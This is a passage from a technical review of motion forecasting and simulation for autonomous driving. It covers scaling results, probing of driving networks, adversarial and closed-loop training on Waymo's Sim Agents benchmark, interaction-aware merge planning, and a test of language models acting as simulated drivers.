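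The result is good evidence that scale helps within one design. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a cautious vehicle that avoids every collision still fails if it falls well behind the human. The total combines three kinds of failure, so collisions might have fallen faster or more slowly than the total. Baniodeh and colleagues also tuned each model's progress bonus on the test scenarios, which could make the results look slightly better than they should. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that more data and compute can improve real-world driving, but the study tested only simulated driving.

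### More rollouts or a larger model

Baniodeh and colleagues also varied the amount of computing per forecast by sampling 8 to 1,024 rollouts from three models of different sizes and reducing them to six paths. More rollouts lowered the errors and raised mAP for every model, though the gains shrank as the number grew. A small model with many rollouts could match a larger one with few, but beyond a certain amount of computing, which differed for each model, a larger model with fewer rollouts did better. They suggest that a car could use more computing on difficult scenes and less on easy ones.

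### Learning from watching other drivers

A test car records its own driver and the vehicles around it. To find out how useful the surrounding vehicles are as training data, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models without the test car's path, then tested how well they forecast its movement. The models did reasonably well, and they improved with more compute at a similar rate to models trained on the test car's path.

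Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful as two to three miles of the test car's own driving. Part of the difference probably comes from the sensors, which measure the test car's own motion precisely but lose sight of other vehicles or misjudge their positions. The same cars recorded both sets of drivers, on the same roads and in the same traffic, so recordings from other companies' cars or from roadside cameras could be less useful.

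### What the networks learn without named modes

MotionLM represents motion as a sequence of tokens, with no list of manoeuvres, so it needs no rule for switching modes when a driver follows the lane for two seconds and then pulls out. It is harder to tell whether the model has learned something like a mode.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers. If the probe can recover a quantity, the network represents it in an accessible form. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) trained probes on three motion transformers that output whole paths instead of tokens. The probes recovered the vehicle's speed, its direction and whether it was accelerating. That alone is weak evidence that the networks use these quantities, because they receive speed and heading as inputs. But Taş and Wagner also took the typical difference between the internal numbers for slow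 and fast vehicles and added it to those of a new vehicle. The forecast changed as expected and remained a path that a vehicle could drive, so the networks do use these quantities in their forecasts.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested whether driving models represent where a neighbouring vehicle will be one to four seconds later. They divided the area around the vehicle into 64 squares and used a probe to predict which one the neighbour would be in. For SMART, a token model that forecasts many vehicles together, the probe's advantage over one that used only the raw inputs held steady or grew slightly from one second to four, while for a behavioural cloning model it shrank. More data improved the cloning model's predictions much less when vehicles were turning than when they were going straight.

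Jeon and colleagues also examined simulated near-collisions and found that the driving policies often represented the dangerous vehicle's motion too late to help. When they corrected the internal prediction by hand, the planned path usually became safer. A policy can therefore have a good average score and still lack information about the vehicle that matters most.

Models without named modes are harder to inspect and fix. In a hybrid automaton, engineers can read the condition for a lane change and correct it. A token model has no explicit lane-change probability, so they have to estimate it by counting the rollouts that contain a lane change. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 53% chance that none of 64 rollouts will contain one.

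It is also difficult to make a token model simulate a particular kind of driver. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, point out that token models imitate recorded driving without any setting for caution or speed, and can drift towards the most common behaviour. Their own model, which is not a token model, adds four adjustable settings for each driver. They found speed easier to control than safety, because collisions and near-misses are rare in the data.

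A forecaster can also predict road users' intentions alongside their paths. Sun, Yue and colleagues did this in *IMPACT*, partly to make the forecasts easier to interpret, and took second place in Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge.

Because neural networks are hard to interpret, Waymo (2026) uses a separate safety system in the car. This system checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that risk a collision. It stops some bad plans but doesn't explain the forecasts behind them. It also needs some forecast of the other vehicles to judge the risk of a collision.

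### Benchmark results for eight-second forecasts

Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page ranks forecasts for pairs of road users by soft mAP, a version of mAP that does not penalise extra correct forecasts. The table gives results from a comparison Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026. A miss means none of the six forecasts put both road users close enough to their true positions.

| Model | Joint minFDE (m) | Miss rate | Soft mAP |
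|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1.69 | 37.8% | 0.298 |
| Sun and colleagues | 2.27 | 43.2% | 0.272 |
| RetroMotion | 2.09 | 43.5% | 0.256 |
| Waymo's recurrent baseline | 5.03 | 77.5% | 0.069 |

MotionLM's minFDE in 2023 was 2.01 m, but Waymo changed its metrics in 2024, so this score may not be comparable with later ones. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is running no formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, so newer entries may have overtaken these results.

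The best entry misses more than a third of the pairs. For single road users, the model from Zhou and colleagues misses about 12%. If its errors on two road users were independent, it would miss about 23% of pairs. Pairs are harder partly because Waymo selects them for their interactions and partly because one forecast has to be right about both road users.

These distances are also averages over three, five and eight seconds, so they understate the error at eight seconds. In the vehicle forecasts of Demmler and colleagues, that error was about 1.7 times the average. If the joint forecasts follow the same pattern, the leading entry's best guess is off by about 3 m after eight seconds.

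## Training driver models in simulated traffic

Cloned policies and token models such as MotionLM learn from recorded situations, but in a rollout their own small errors lead them into different ones. Researchers can narrow this gap by letting the model drive during training. It starts in a recorded scene, drives for several seconds, and receives a training signal for every situation it reaches, including those where it has drifted towards the shoulder or come too close to the car ahead.

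Finding that signal is the hard part, because DAgger's method of asking the expert doesn't work for recorded traffic. Researchers have instead used a classifier's output, the recorded path, a benchmark score or a hand-written reward.

Fan and Han (2026) point out in *Hi-FLoop* that an early error in one car's position can change which vehicles are its neighbours and who has right of way, and so how other road users should respond. If a rollout puts a car one metre too far forward at an intersection, two cars may cross in the wrong order.

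### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a driver policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier looks at a situation and the action taken in it, and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from a recording. Kuefler and colleagues used this objective, which the classifier tries to maximize and the policy tries to minimize:

mean of ln D over recorded pairs + mean of ln(1 − D) over simulated pairs

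If the classifier cannot tell simulated driving from recorded driving, D is 0.5 everywhere and the objective is 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39. Training repeats four steps:

1. Start the simulated car in a recorded scene and let the policy drive.
2. Train the classifier to output high values for recorded pairs and low values for simulated ones.
3. Give each simulated moment a reward of −ln(1 − D).
4. Adjust the policy to raise its total reward, with a limit on how far it can change in one update, because reward estimates from rollouts are noisy.

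The reward is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. Unlike a cloning loss, it can be computed in every situation the car reaches, even off the road. Training maximizes the total reward over the whole rollout, so the policy can learn to brake uncomfortably hard to avoid a collision three seconds later.

Because the reward is never negative, the policy also has an incentive to keep the rollout going. Kuefler and colleagues ended a rollout early if the car crashed, left the road or reversed. A car that receives a reward of 0.69 per step collects 69 over ten seconds, but only 21 if it crashes after three (ignoring any discount on later rewards). Some of the policy's safety may therefore come from this rule rather than from imitating people.

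### The highway test

Kuefler and colleagues compared cloned and adversarially trained policies, each with and without recurrence, on the two NGSIM freeways. For every model, they simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each. The model drove one car while the other cars followed their recorded paths, except that a car about to hit the model's car from behind could brake according to the IDM.

Of the cloned networks, the one without recurrence outperformed the adversarial policies for about the first two seconds. After that, the adversarial policies were more stable. Only they and a rule-based driver using the IDM and MOBIL stayed on the road for long stretches. The adversarial policies also changed lanes about as often as real drivers.

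Recurrence improved the policy trained adversarially but made little difference to the one trained by behavioral cloning. Memory helps a network interpret past observations, but the network still has to learn how to recover from its mistakes.

On a straight road, the recurrent adversarial policy alternated between small left and right turns instead of holding the wheel still. One likely reason is that the classifier scores each moment separately, without the previous action as input, so it rates each small turn as normal. A planner that uses sideways movement to detect lane changes could mistake this wobble for the start of one.

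The replayed traffic also distorted the collision counts. The rule-based driver should not cause collisions, yet it had about as many as the recurrent adversarial policy. Kuefler and colleagues suggest this happened because the other cars could not react fully when the simulated car left its recorded path.

In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' later five-second test, an adversarially trained network had a larger position error than constant speed on both NGSIM and highD. Several differences could explain this:

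- **Neighbours.** The later test had the model drive 20 cars at once, so one car's errors changed the inputs of the others. In the earlier test, the neighbours' recorded motion gave the policy information about the future.
- **Baseline.** Kuefler and colleagues did not test constant speed. Their nearest equivalent drew each action at random from a fixed bell curve. If the acceleration has a spread of 1 m/s², independent draws ten times a second put the car about 2 m out after five seconds.
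- **Objective.** The classifier rewards driving that looks human, not driving that matches one person's path. A simulated driver who changes lanes as often as people do, but at different times, can fool the classifier and still have a large position error.

### The Sim Agents benchmark

Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. A model receives a map and about one second of history, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times for every road user in the scene, up to 128.

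The score measures how probable the recorded outcome is, based on the 32 rollouts. If the recorded car did not crash and 31 of the 32 rollouts also have no crash, the probability is about 0.97. For a quantity such as speed, the rollouts' values form a histogram, and the score is higher when more of them lie near the recorded value.

A weighted average combines ten such measures. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the 2025 weights:

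| Group | Measures and weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning rate, change in turning rate (0.05 each) | 0.20 |
| Interaction | Collision (0.25), distance to the nearest road user (0.10), time to collision (0.10) | 0.45 |
| Map | Leaving the road (0.25), distance to the road edge (0.05), running a red light (0.05) | 0.35 |

Collisions and leaving the road make up half of the total score. Lu and colleagues report a score of 0.3985 for a constant-velocity model and 0.8330 for the recorded driving itself, which is a rough ceiling. They took the second figure from earlier work, which may have used slightly different rules.

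### Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own rollouts

In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) use the recorded path to correct a token model's rollouts. This is difficult because a rollout may follow a different but equally reasonable manoeuvre than the recorded one.

Suppose a recorded driver turned left, and the model gives a 50% chance to going straight, 30% to turning right and 20% to turning left. A rollout sampled from these probabilities leaves the recorded path 80% of the time. Training the model to return from a right turn to the left-turn path would teach it a manoeuvre that nobody makes.

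Their method, CAT-K (short for "closest among top K"), keeps the rollout near the recording. After ordinary cloning, it does the following for every road user at each half-second step:

1. From the simulated position, find which of the model's 2,048 tokens would land closest to the next recorded position. Label that token as correct.
2. List the K tokens that the model considers most probable.
3. Move the road user with whichever of those K tokens lands closest to the recorded position.

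Training then raises the probability of the correct tokens. For example, suppose the recorded car covers 7.0 m in each half-second, and the model's probable tokens cover 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9 m. The rollout takes the 7.2 m token and starts the next step 0.2 m too far forward. The correct token for that step covers 6.8 m, so the model learns to correct its own error.

With K = 1, the rollout always follows the model's most likely token. With K = 2,048, it follows the recording as closely as the tokens allow, which amounts to ordinary behavior cloning. Zhang and colleagues compared several settings on 880 validation scenes.

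| Fine-tuning method | Sim Agents score |
|---|---|
| None, only the original cloning | 0.7581 |
| More cloning | 0.7590 |
| Rollouts that always take the most probable token | 0.6361 |
| Rollouts that draw at random from the top 5 | 0.6478 |
| Closest of the top 5 | 0.7423 |
| Closest of the top 32 | 0.7616 |
| Closest of the top 64 | 0.7602 |

Letting the model drive freely during training made it much worse than giving it no further training, because the recording was no longer a sensible guide to what it should do next. The method needs K, the number of candidate manoeuvres, to be large enough to include the one the driver actually made.

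The fine-tuned model scored 0.7702 on the 2024 leaderboard. The original model, also with seven million parameters, had scored 0.7591, and a version with 102 million parameters had scored 0.7614. Much of the gain over the original model came from extensive tuning of the cloned model, which raised its score to 0.7671 without fine-tuning. The remaining gain of 0.0031 is close to the 0.0026 difference between fine-tuning and more cloning in the table.

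Zhang and colleagues also used the method on a separate model that drives only the autonomous vehicle. In 880 scenes, its collision rate fell from 5.68% to 4.22% (roughly 50 collisions to 37) and its off-road rate fell from 0.53% to 0.35% (roughly five cases to three). The off-road difference could easily be chance.

Another way to learn from a rollout is to pass the error back through every simulated step, as Arbabi and colleagues did with the IDM. Fan and Han warn that the correction for a later step can then reach earlier actions through the simulated positions, which gives the model a shortcut that does not exist in real driving. Some methods block this path between steps. Fan and Han instead freeze the model that drives the first part of the rollout and train a second model to continue from where it ends.

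### Reinforcement fine-tuning

A token loss compares the model's choices with a recording, so it doesn't directly penalise collisions. A collision is also a yes-or-no outcome, which gives ordinary training no gradient to use. Reinforcement learning can use such outcomes because it needs only a reward for each rollout.

Pei and colleagues use the Sim Agents score as the reward. They alternate supervised and reinforcement learning, following the training of the language model DeepSeek-R1. They start with SMART, a token model trained by behavior cloning, and fine-tune it with the method of Zhang and colleagues. They then apply reinforcement learning, followed by a second round of supervised fine-tuning.

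In the reinforcement stage, the model simulates a scene and receives a score r. The update depends on r − 0.77, where 0.77 is roughly the model's average score at the start, so it makes the tokens of a rollout that scores 0.79 more probable and those of one that scores 0.75 less probable. A penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. Reinforcement learning can make the model forget what it learned earlier, so the final supervised round brings it back towards recorded driving.

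The gains are small. In a test on 2% of the validation scenes, the score was 0.7725 after cloning, 0.7734 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.7740 after reinforcement learning and 0.7746 after the final round. Two supervised rounds without reinforcement learning gave 0.7730. Changes of 0.0004 to 0.0006 could be ordinary variation between training runs. The score also depends on the threshold: it was 0.7735 with a threshold of 0.76 and 0.7727 with 0.78. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms lowered the score to between 0.7611 and 0.7701.

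*RLFTSim* (2026) also uses the benchmark's score as its reward, in a leave-one-out version that gives more frequent and less noisy feedback. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) fine-tunes existing token models for one pass through the data, using 32 rollouts per scene and leaving most of the network unchanged.

*AutoWorld* (2026) describes a simulator trained only by imitation. It had the highest score in the table below, slightly above the models tuned on the benchmark's own metric. On a second dataset, nuPlan, its collision rate was 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next best method.

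| Model | Training | Sim Agents score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | None | 0.3985 |
| SMART | Cloning | 0.7814 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cloning, then supervised fine-tuning on rollouts | 0.7846 |
| *RLFTSim* | Reinforcement fine-tuning | 0.7857 |
| Pei and colleagues | Supervised, reinforcement, supervised | 0.7858 |
| *AutoWorld* | Imitation only | 0.7865 |
| Recorded driving | – | 0.8330 |

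All the learned models in the table close between 88% and 89% of the gap in score between constant velocity and recorded driving. The improvement from SMART to AutoWorld is about 1% of that gap.

### Weak points of the score

Scores from different years are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues' method scored 0.7702 under the 2024 rules and 0.7846 under the 2025 rules, which added red-light violations and changed which vehicles count towards time to collision. The leaderboard on Waymo's *sim agents* page still uses the 2025 rules.

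A higher score doesn't always mean safer driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a fine-tuned SMART model with policies that learn mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The SMART model scored highest, at 0.755, but collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. The self-play policies scored 0.68 without human data and 0.725 with a little.

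When Wang and colleagues added a second network to steer a token model away from abnormal behaviour, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7% to 10.8%, but the Sim Agents score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7189. They argue that the benchmark measures similarity to recordings that sometimes omit the reason for a driver's action, so behaviour that makes no sense in the full scene can score well.

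Their figures suggest another reason. The average displacement error of the rollouts improved from 3.88 m to 3.55 m, but the error of the best rollout worsened from 1.99 m to 3.34 m. The best rollout was then hardly better than the average one, so the rollouts must have been nearly identical. The added network seems to have removed much of the variety along with the collisions, and a planner needs that variety to prepare for less likely manoeuvres.

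Wang and colleagues also note that the benchmark evaluates only selected road users. When they counted every moving road user, the fine-tuned SMART model, which is close to the top of the leaderboard, had collisions in 15.7% of scenes. That is about three times the 5.2% they found when replaying the recordings. The collisions in the recordings are probably due to errors in the measured positions and sizes of vehicles.

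The score also does not measure forecasting accuracy. In Pei and colleagues' validation test, their full training scheme produced a higher score than a single supervised round (0.7746 versus 0.7734) but a worse minADE (1.42 m versus 1.40 m).

### Simulating how the other drivers react

In *ForSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that supervised fine-tuning on rollouts follows only one manoeuvre per scene. Their method starts with a policy that proposes many candidate paths for a car, then simulates each path and gives it a hand-written reward. Training makes the candidates with rewards above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

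The result of these simulations depends on what the other cars do. An earlier method, RIFT, has each of them continue its current action. If a car pulls into a gap, the simulated driver behind never brakes, so a reasonable merge may look like a crash and the policy learns to avoid it. At every step, ForSim predicts the other drivers' motion again and lets the merging car replan. The car chooses the new path closest to its original candidate, so that it keeps trying to merge.

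In CARLA, ForSim had 3.95 collisions per kilometre, compared with 6.83 for RIFT, and the cars travelled about as far. The share of uncomfortable driving was also lower, at 57% rather than 77%. These are averages of three training runs, and the collision figures have spreads of 1.57 for ForSim and 2.62 for RIFT, so the reduction in collisions is uncertain.

The evidence that step-by-step reactions caused the improvement is mixed. The table shows ForSim with three ways of simulating the other cars.

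| Other cars in the simulation | Collisions per km | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their current action | 4.97 | 0.91% |
| Follow one prediction made at the start | 3.41 | 2.31% |
| Follow a new prediction at every step | 3.95 | 0.34% |

Updating the predictions kept cars on the road more reliably, but a single prediction led to slightly fewer collisions. The collision figures have spreads of about 1.5, so their ranges overlap and the differences could be due to chance.

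Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, train a model to predict the autonomous vehicle's own path. During training, the model predicts several six-second paths, and the simulated vehicle spends two seconds following the one closest to the recorded path. The model then has to predict a way back to the recorded path from the vehicle's new position. They simulate two seconds at a time because a shorter rollout contains too little drift to learn from, and a longer one leaves too little of the six seconds for the correction.

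A second network moves the surrounding cars. It accounts for the autonomous vehicle's position and gives each car a goal taken from its recorded future, which keeps the traffic from wandering. Yadav and Meisen argue that if every neighbour replayed its recording, the vehicle could learn to wait for a gap that is certain to appear and never learn to negotiate for one. Training worked best with a mixture of cars that reacted and cars that replayed their recordings.

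Compared with training on recordings alone, the method cut the collision rate by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and up to 79.5% on DeepScenario, a dataset that includes dense intersections. These maximum reductions occurred when the vehicle updated its plan frequently. All the surrounding cars in the tests replayed their recordings, so the results show that the vehicle recovers better from its own errors, but not that it negotiates better with drivers who react.

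## Using forecasts to plan when other drivers react

An autonomous vehicle merging or turning across traffic has to choose a path while other drivers respond to its movements. Its planner generates several candidate paths, scores each one against the forecast positions of other road users, and follows the best one for a fraction of a second. It then repeats the process, including the forecast, using new positions from the sensors.

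### One cycle of a planner

PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built on the IDM, is a simple example. Each cycle has six steps:

1. Find the centreline of the lanes along the route.
2. Forecast every other road user at constant velocity.
3. Draw up 15 candidate paths by running the IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, on the centreline and 1 m to either side of it.
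4. Simulate each candidate for four seconds, including the errors the vehicle's controller makes when it tries to follow a path.
5. Score the candidates on safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and choose the best.
6. If even the best path would lead to a collision within two seconds, brake hard instead.

On nuPlan, a benchmark of 15-second simulations that start from real recordings, the planner scored 92 out of 100 in traffic that reacts to it. Without the forecasts in step 2 it scored 86, so even constant-velocity forecasts helped. It probably still did well without them because the IDM already slows for the car ahead.

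### Early errors and late decisions

The vehicle acts on the first part of a plan before it can correct that part. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of the chosen path. In PDM-Hybrid, a network shifts PDM-Closed's path towards the one a human driver would take. Dauner and colleagues showed the effect by varying how far into the path these shifts begin. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds.

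| Network changes the path from | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 58 | 87 |
| 2 s | 92 | 84 |
| 2.5 s | 92 | 84 |
| 3 s | 92 | 72 |

When the network changed the first two seconds of the path, the closed-loop score fell by 34 points. Changes to the rest of the path did not affect the score, because the vehicle never drove that part.

This experiment concerns the vehicle's own path, but the timing of errors also matters in forecasts of other cars. If a forecast misplaces a nearby car half a second from now, the vehicle may act on the error before a new forecast can correct it. A planner that updates every 0.3 seconds can revise a five-second prediction 16 times before the five seconds have passed.

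The later seconds of a forecast determine whether an action is safe when the vehicle cannot undo it. Suppose the vehicle is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic and needs 15 m to clear the oncoming lane. At 2 m/s² that takes 3.9 seconds. An oncoming car 60 m away at a steady 14 m/s arrives after 4.3 seconds, so the turn is just possible. If that driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the car arrives after 3.8 seconds and hits the vehicle. After one second, the car's positions in the two cases differ by only half a metre. After two seconds they differ by 2 m, but by then the vehicle has moved 4 m and may be partly in the oncoming lane.

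### A merge that depends on the other driver

In the left turn, the oncoming driver might also brake when they see the vehicle pull out. A forecast made without using the vehicle's plan cannot include that response.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is on an on-ramp at 20 m/s, beside a lane of cars travelling at the same speed with 25 m between them. The vehicle is 5 m long, so in the middle of a gap it would have 10 m in front and 10 m behind. Its planner accepts a merge only if the gap behind will reach 20 m (one second at this speed) within five seconds. A constant-velocity forecast keeps the follower 10 m behind, so the planner rejects every gap and the vehicle stops at the end of the ramp.

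If the forecast accounts for the follower slowing at 1 m/s², the gap behind grows to 22.5 m in five seconds and the planner accepts the merge. But a planner can rely too much on this reaction. If the vehicle has slowed to 17 m/s by the time it moves over, and the driver behind speeds up at 1 m/s² to close the gap instead of yielding, the cars collide after 2.4 seconds.

A planner can weigh the two responses by their probabilities. For example, 80% of drivers might yield, and the planner might assign a penalty of 1,000 points to a crash and 50 to waiting for another gap.

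- Merging now costs 200 on average, so waiting is better. A planner that considers only the most likely response would expect no cost and merge.
- The vehicle could also move towards the lane line for a second, at a cost of 5, and watch. Suppose 90% of yielding drivers slow in that second, and 10% of the others do. If the driver slows, the probability of yielding rises to 97%, and merging then costs only 27 on average. If the driver does not slow, the vehicle waits. The average cost of this option is 38, the lowest of the three.

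The best choice depends heavily on the 80% figure. In the Nanjing lane changes after a crash, a driver in the target lane closed the gap 79% of the time. At that rate, merging in front of a driver who had slowed would still carry an average penalty of 295, so the vehicle should wait.

### Forecasts conditioned on the vehicle's plan

Schmerling, Leung and colleagues trained a model of such reactions on data from pairs of people in a driving simulator (*Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, 2017). The two drivers had to swap lanes within 135 m, as cars do at a busy junction where some join the motorway and others leave. Nineteen pairs drove 1,105 trials at about 29 m/s. The starting positions made it unclear who would go first. When both cars had the same speed, the one in the left lane passed in front in 38% of trials.

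Their network reads the past motion of both cars and one candidate plan for the autonomous vehicle, then predicts the human's accelerations over the next 1.5 seconds. The prediction is a mixture of modes, such as speeding up or braking, which the network learns without labels. Within each mode, a recurrent network samples one action at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, so a single mode can include braking that starts at the third or fourth time step. A version without this step-by-step variation could not predict sudden changes, such as a driver lifting off the accelerator.

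The planner uses the network to search for the cheapest plan:

1. Divide the next 1.5 seconds into five windows of 0.3 seconds. In each, the vehicle can choose one of four accelerations and steer towards either lane, which gives eight actions.
2. The vehicle is already carrying out the first window, so list the 8⁴ = 4,096 possible plans for the other four.
3. For each plan, draw 16 human responses and average the costs. The vehicle pays for near-collisions, for hard acceleration and for being far from its target lane, and earns a small reward when the cars are moving apart along the road.
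4. Draw 1,024 responses for each of the best 32 plans and pick the one with the lowest average cost.
5. Carry out the next 0.3 seconds of that plan and start again.

This takes about 98,000 simulated responses, which one graphics card computed in 0.25 seconds. At 29 m/s, a car reaches the end of the road in 4.7 seconds, well after the forecast ends. Schmerling and colleagues doubt that anyone can trust interactive forecasts over long horizons, so they penalize being in the wrong lane more heavily as the end of the road approaches.

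In test drives with a person, the vehicle moved towards the lane line early, much like the third option in the merge. In one trial the person braked and the vehicle went first. In another the person kept accelerating, so the vehicle braked instead. These examples show that the planner can change its plan, but Schmerling and colleagues give no success rate because they consider good behaviour here almost impossible to measure. They also criticise planners that expect a single response, and cite Google's report on a crash of one of its autonomous vehicles in February 2016.

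Because the network receives the vehicle's whole plan, it may treat a correlation as a reaction, as one version of MotionLM did. For example, if one driver in the recordings braked because another was already speeding up, the network could predict that braking makes the other driver speed up.

Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Autonomous Driving via Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Action Policies*, point out that people may drive differently in a simulator, where a crash has no consequences. They instead trained a model on recorded traffic and used it both to forecast other drivers and to propose plans for the vehicle. The planner therefore compares manoeuvres a person might choose in that scene, rather than a fixed list of 4,096 manoeuvres. The model uses only what the vehicle could observe within 70 m, because the vehicle has no access to what another driver sees.

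### Planning for every likely mode

A planner that averages penalties over the forecast's modes will choose a path with a small chance of a crash if the penalty for waiting is high enough. The alternative is to require a path that stays clear of the other car in every likely mode.

In *Modelling Human Driving Behavior for Constrained Model Predictive Control in Mixed Traffic*, Bethge, Morabito and colleagues used forecasts of another car's path to plan at an intersection without traffic lights. They defined six modes by where the other car enters and leaves, and trained a small network for each mode to forecast the car's path over three seconds. Every tenth of a second, the method compares the car's path so far with recorded paths and updates the probability of each mode. The planner must stay at least 2 m or 5 m, depending on the manoeuvre, from the forecast position in every mode whose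 probability is at least about 0.17.

In the main example, the other car drove straight on while the vehicle turned right. Two modes stayed above the threshold for the first 6.4 seconds, so the vehicle had to allow for both. In tests that combined the six modes with three manoeuvres for the vehicle, the centres of the two cars were always at least 4.6 m apart.

In the merge, the 20% probability that the other driver won't yield is above the threshold, so this planner would wait. If that driver slowed, the probability would fall to 3% and the vehicle could go. But the planner has no protection against a manoeuvre with a 16% chance, because that falls below the threshold. The forecast for each mode also doesn't depend on the vehicle's plan, so in dense traffic this planner could freeze on the ramp like the first one.

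### Language models as merging drivers

To test a merge in simulation, developers need simulated drivers who react. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) tested whether two 2025 language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could act as those drivers without any training on driving data.

Two cars approached a merge point from separate branches. Neither had right of way, and each driver controlled only acceleration. A separate copy of the same language model drove each car. Once a second, each copy received both cars' speeds and positions, a short history and its own previous plan. It then chose whether to go first or yield, and returned accelerations for the next four seconds. The car carried out the first second of that plan before the next request. Each model drove 110 trials across 11 starting conditions that pairs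 of people had driven earlier.

| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap when the first car merged | 3.9 m | 9.3 m | 3.8 m |

Like people, o3 and Gemini tended to let the car with the larger projected lead at the merge point go first. But when the projected lead was the same, people were less likely to go first in the faster car, which had started further back. Speed had no clear effect on o3, and Gemini was more likely to go first in the faster car.

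Without the prompt's instruction to behave like a human, Gemini's collision rate fell to 14.5%, though with only 55 trials this could be chance. Without its previous plan in the prompt, o3 responded to speed more like people do, but had more collisions. Newer models may do better. A planner tested only among o3 drivers would encounter gaps more than twice as large as people leave, so it would look safer than it is.

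### When open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree

*NuPlan* (2021) defines one open-loop test and two closed-loop tests. The other cars replay their recorded paths in one closed-loop test and react to the planner's car in the other. Dauner and colleagues ran all three tests.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
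| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open, a small network, had the best open-loop score of any planner, even though it used only the route's centreline and the vehicle's own motion and had no information about other road users. In closed-loop tests, its small errors built up, and in one example it drove off the road.

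*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found the same split between learned and rule-based planners on nuPlan. It warned that the test may favour planners that use the IDM, because the reacting cars follow the same formula. However, the rule-based planners also scored higher among replayed cars. The recorded human path scores 14 points lower among reacting cars than among replayed ones, so the scores depend on the simulated drivers as well as on the planner.

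The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts its own vehicle's path, so the table does not show whether better forecasts of other drivers help. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* by running eight forecasters with each of two planners in simulated dense traffic. The driving score combined safety, average speed and comfort.

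ADE on recorded scenes did not predict the driving score. With the simpler planner there was no clear relationship, and with the more sophisticated one, higher error went with better driving. ADE measured during the simulated drives predicted the score much better. Tran and colleagues attribute this to a "dynamics gap", in which the forecast changes what the vehicle does, which changes what the other drivers do, so the traffic no longer matches the recordings. They estimate that this gap accounts for 77% of the mismatch between recorded-scene ADE and driving score for the simpler planner and 70% for the other.

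Their figures imply that the correlation between forecast error and driving score changed from about 0 to −0.77 for the simpler planner and from 0.65 to −0.51 for the other. With eight forecasters, only the −0.77 is clearly different from zero. Poor driving could also cause some of the forecast error, because a vehicle that brakes abruptly makes the surrounding traffic harder to forecast.

Computing speed also mattered. Tran and colleagues ran the sophisticated planner in real time, then slowed the simulation to give the planner more time to compute. The table shows the driving score, where higher is better.

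| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Real time | Slowed 10 times | Slowed 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a transformer | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Most similar recorded paths | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, slower forecasters left the planner less time to search for a good plan. When the planner had 30 times as long, the LSTM did better than constant velocity but still did not beat constant acceleration.

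Rahmani and colleagues object to displacement error for a different reason. A model can closely match recorded paths without reproducing why drivers took them, so it may not predict inattention, misjudgement, or how people will respond to autonomous vehicles that were absent from the recordings. They also point out that recordings do not show what a driver would have done if another vehicle had acted differently. This also limits plan-conditioned forecasts, even those with low error.

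### Realistic drivers as training partners

How closely a driver model matches human data may also be a poor guide to how well it trains a planner. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) fitted three rule-based and three neural models to highD and added two that drove at random. They used reinforcement learning to train a driving policy in traffic controlled by each model, then tested every policy in all eight kinds of traffic.

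No measure of similarity to human driving reliably identified the model that trained the best policy. Comparing speeds, for example, led to a fairly good model for driving but to the worst one in a second experiment, where a robot took an object from a person's hand.

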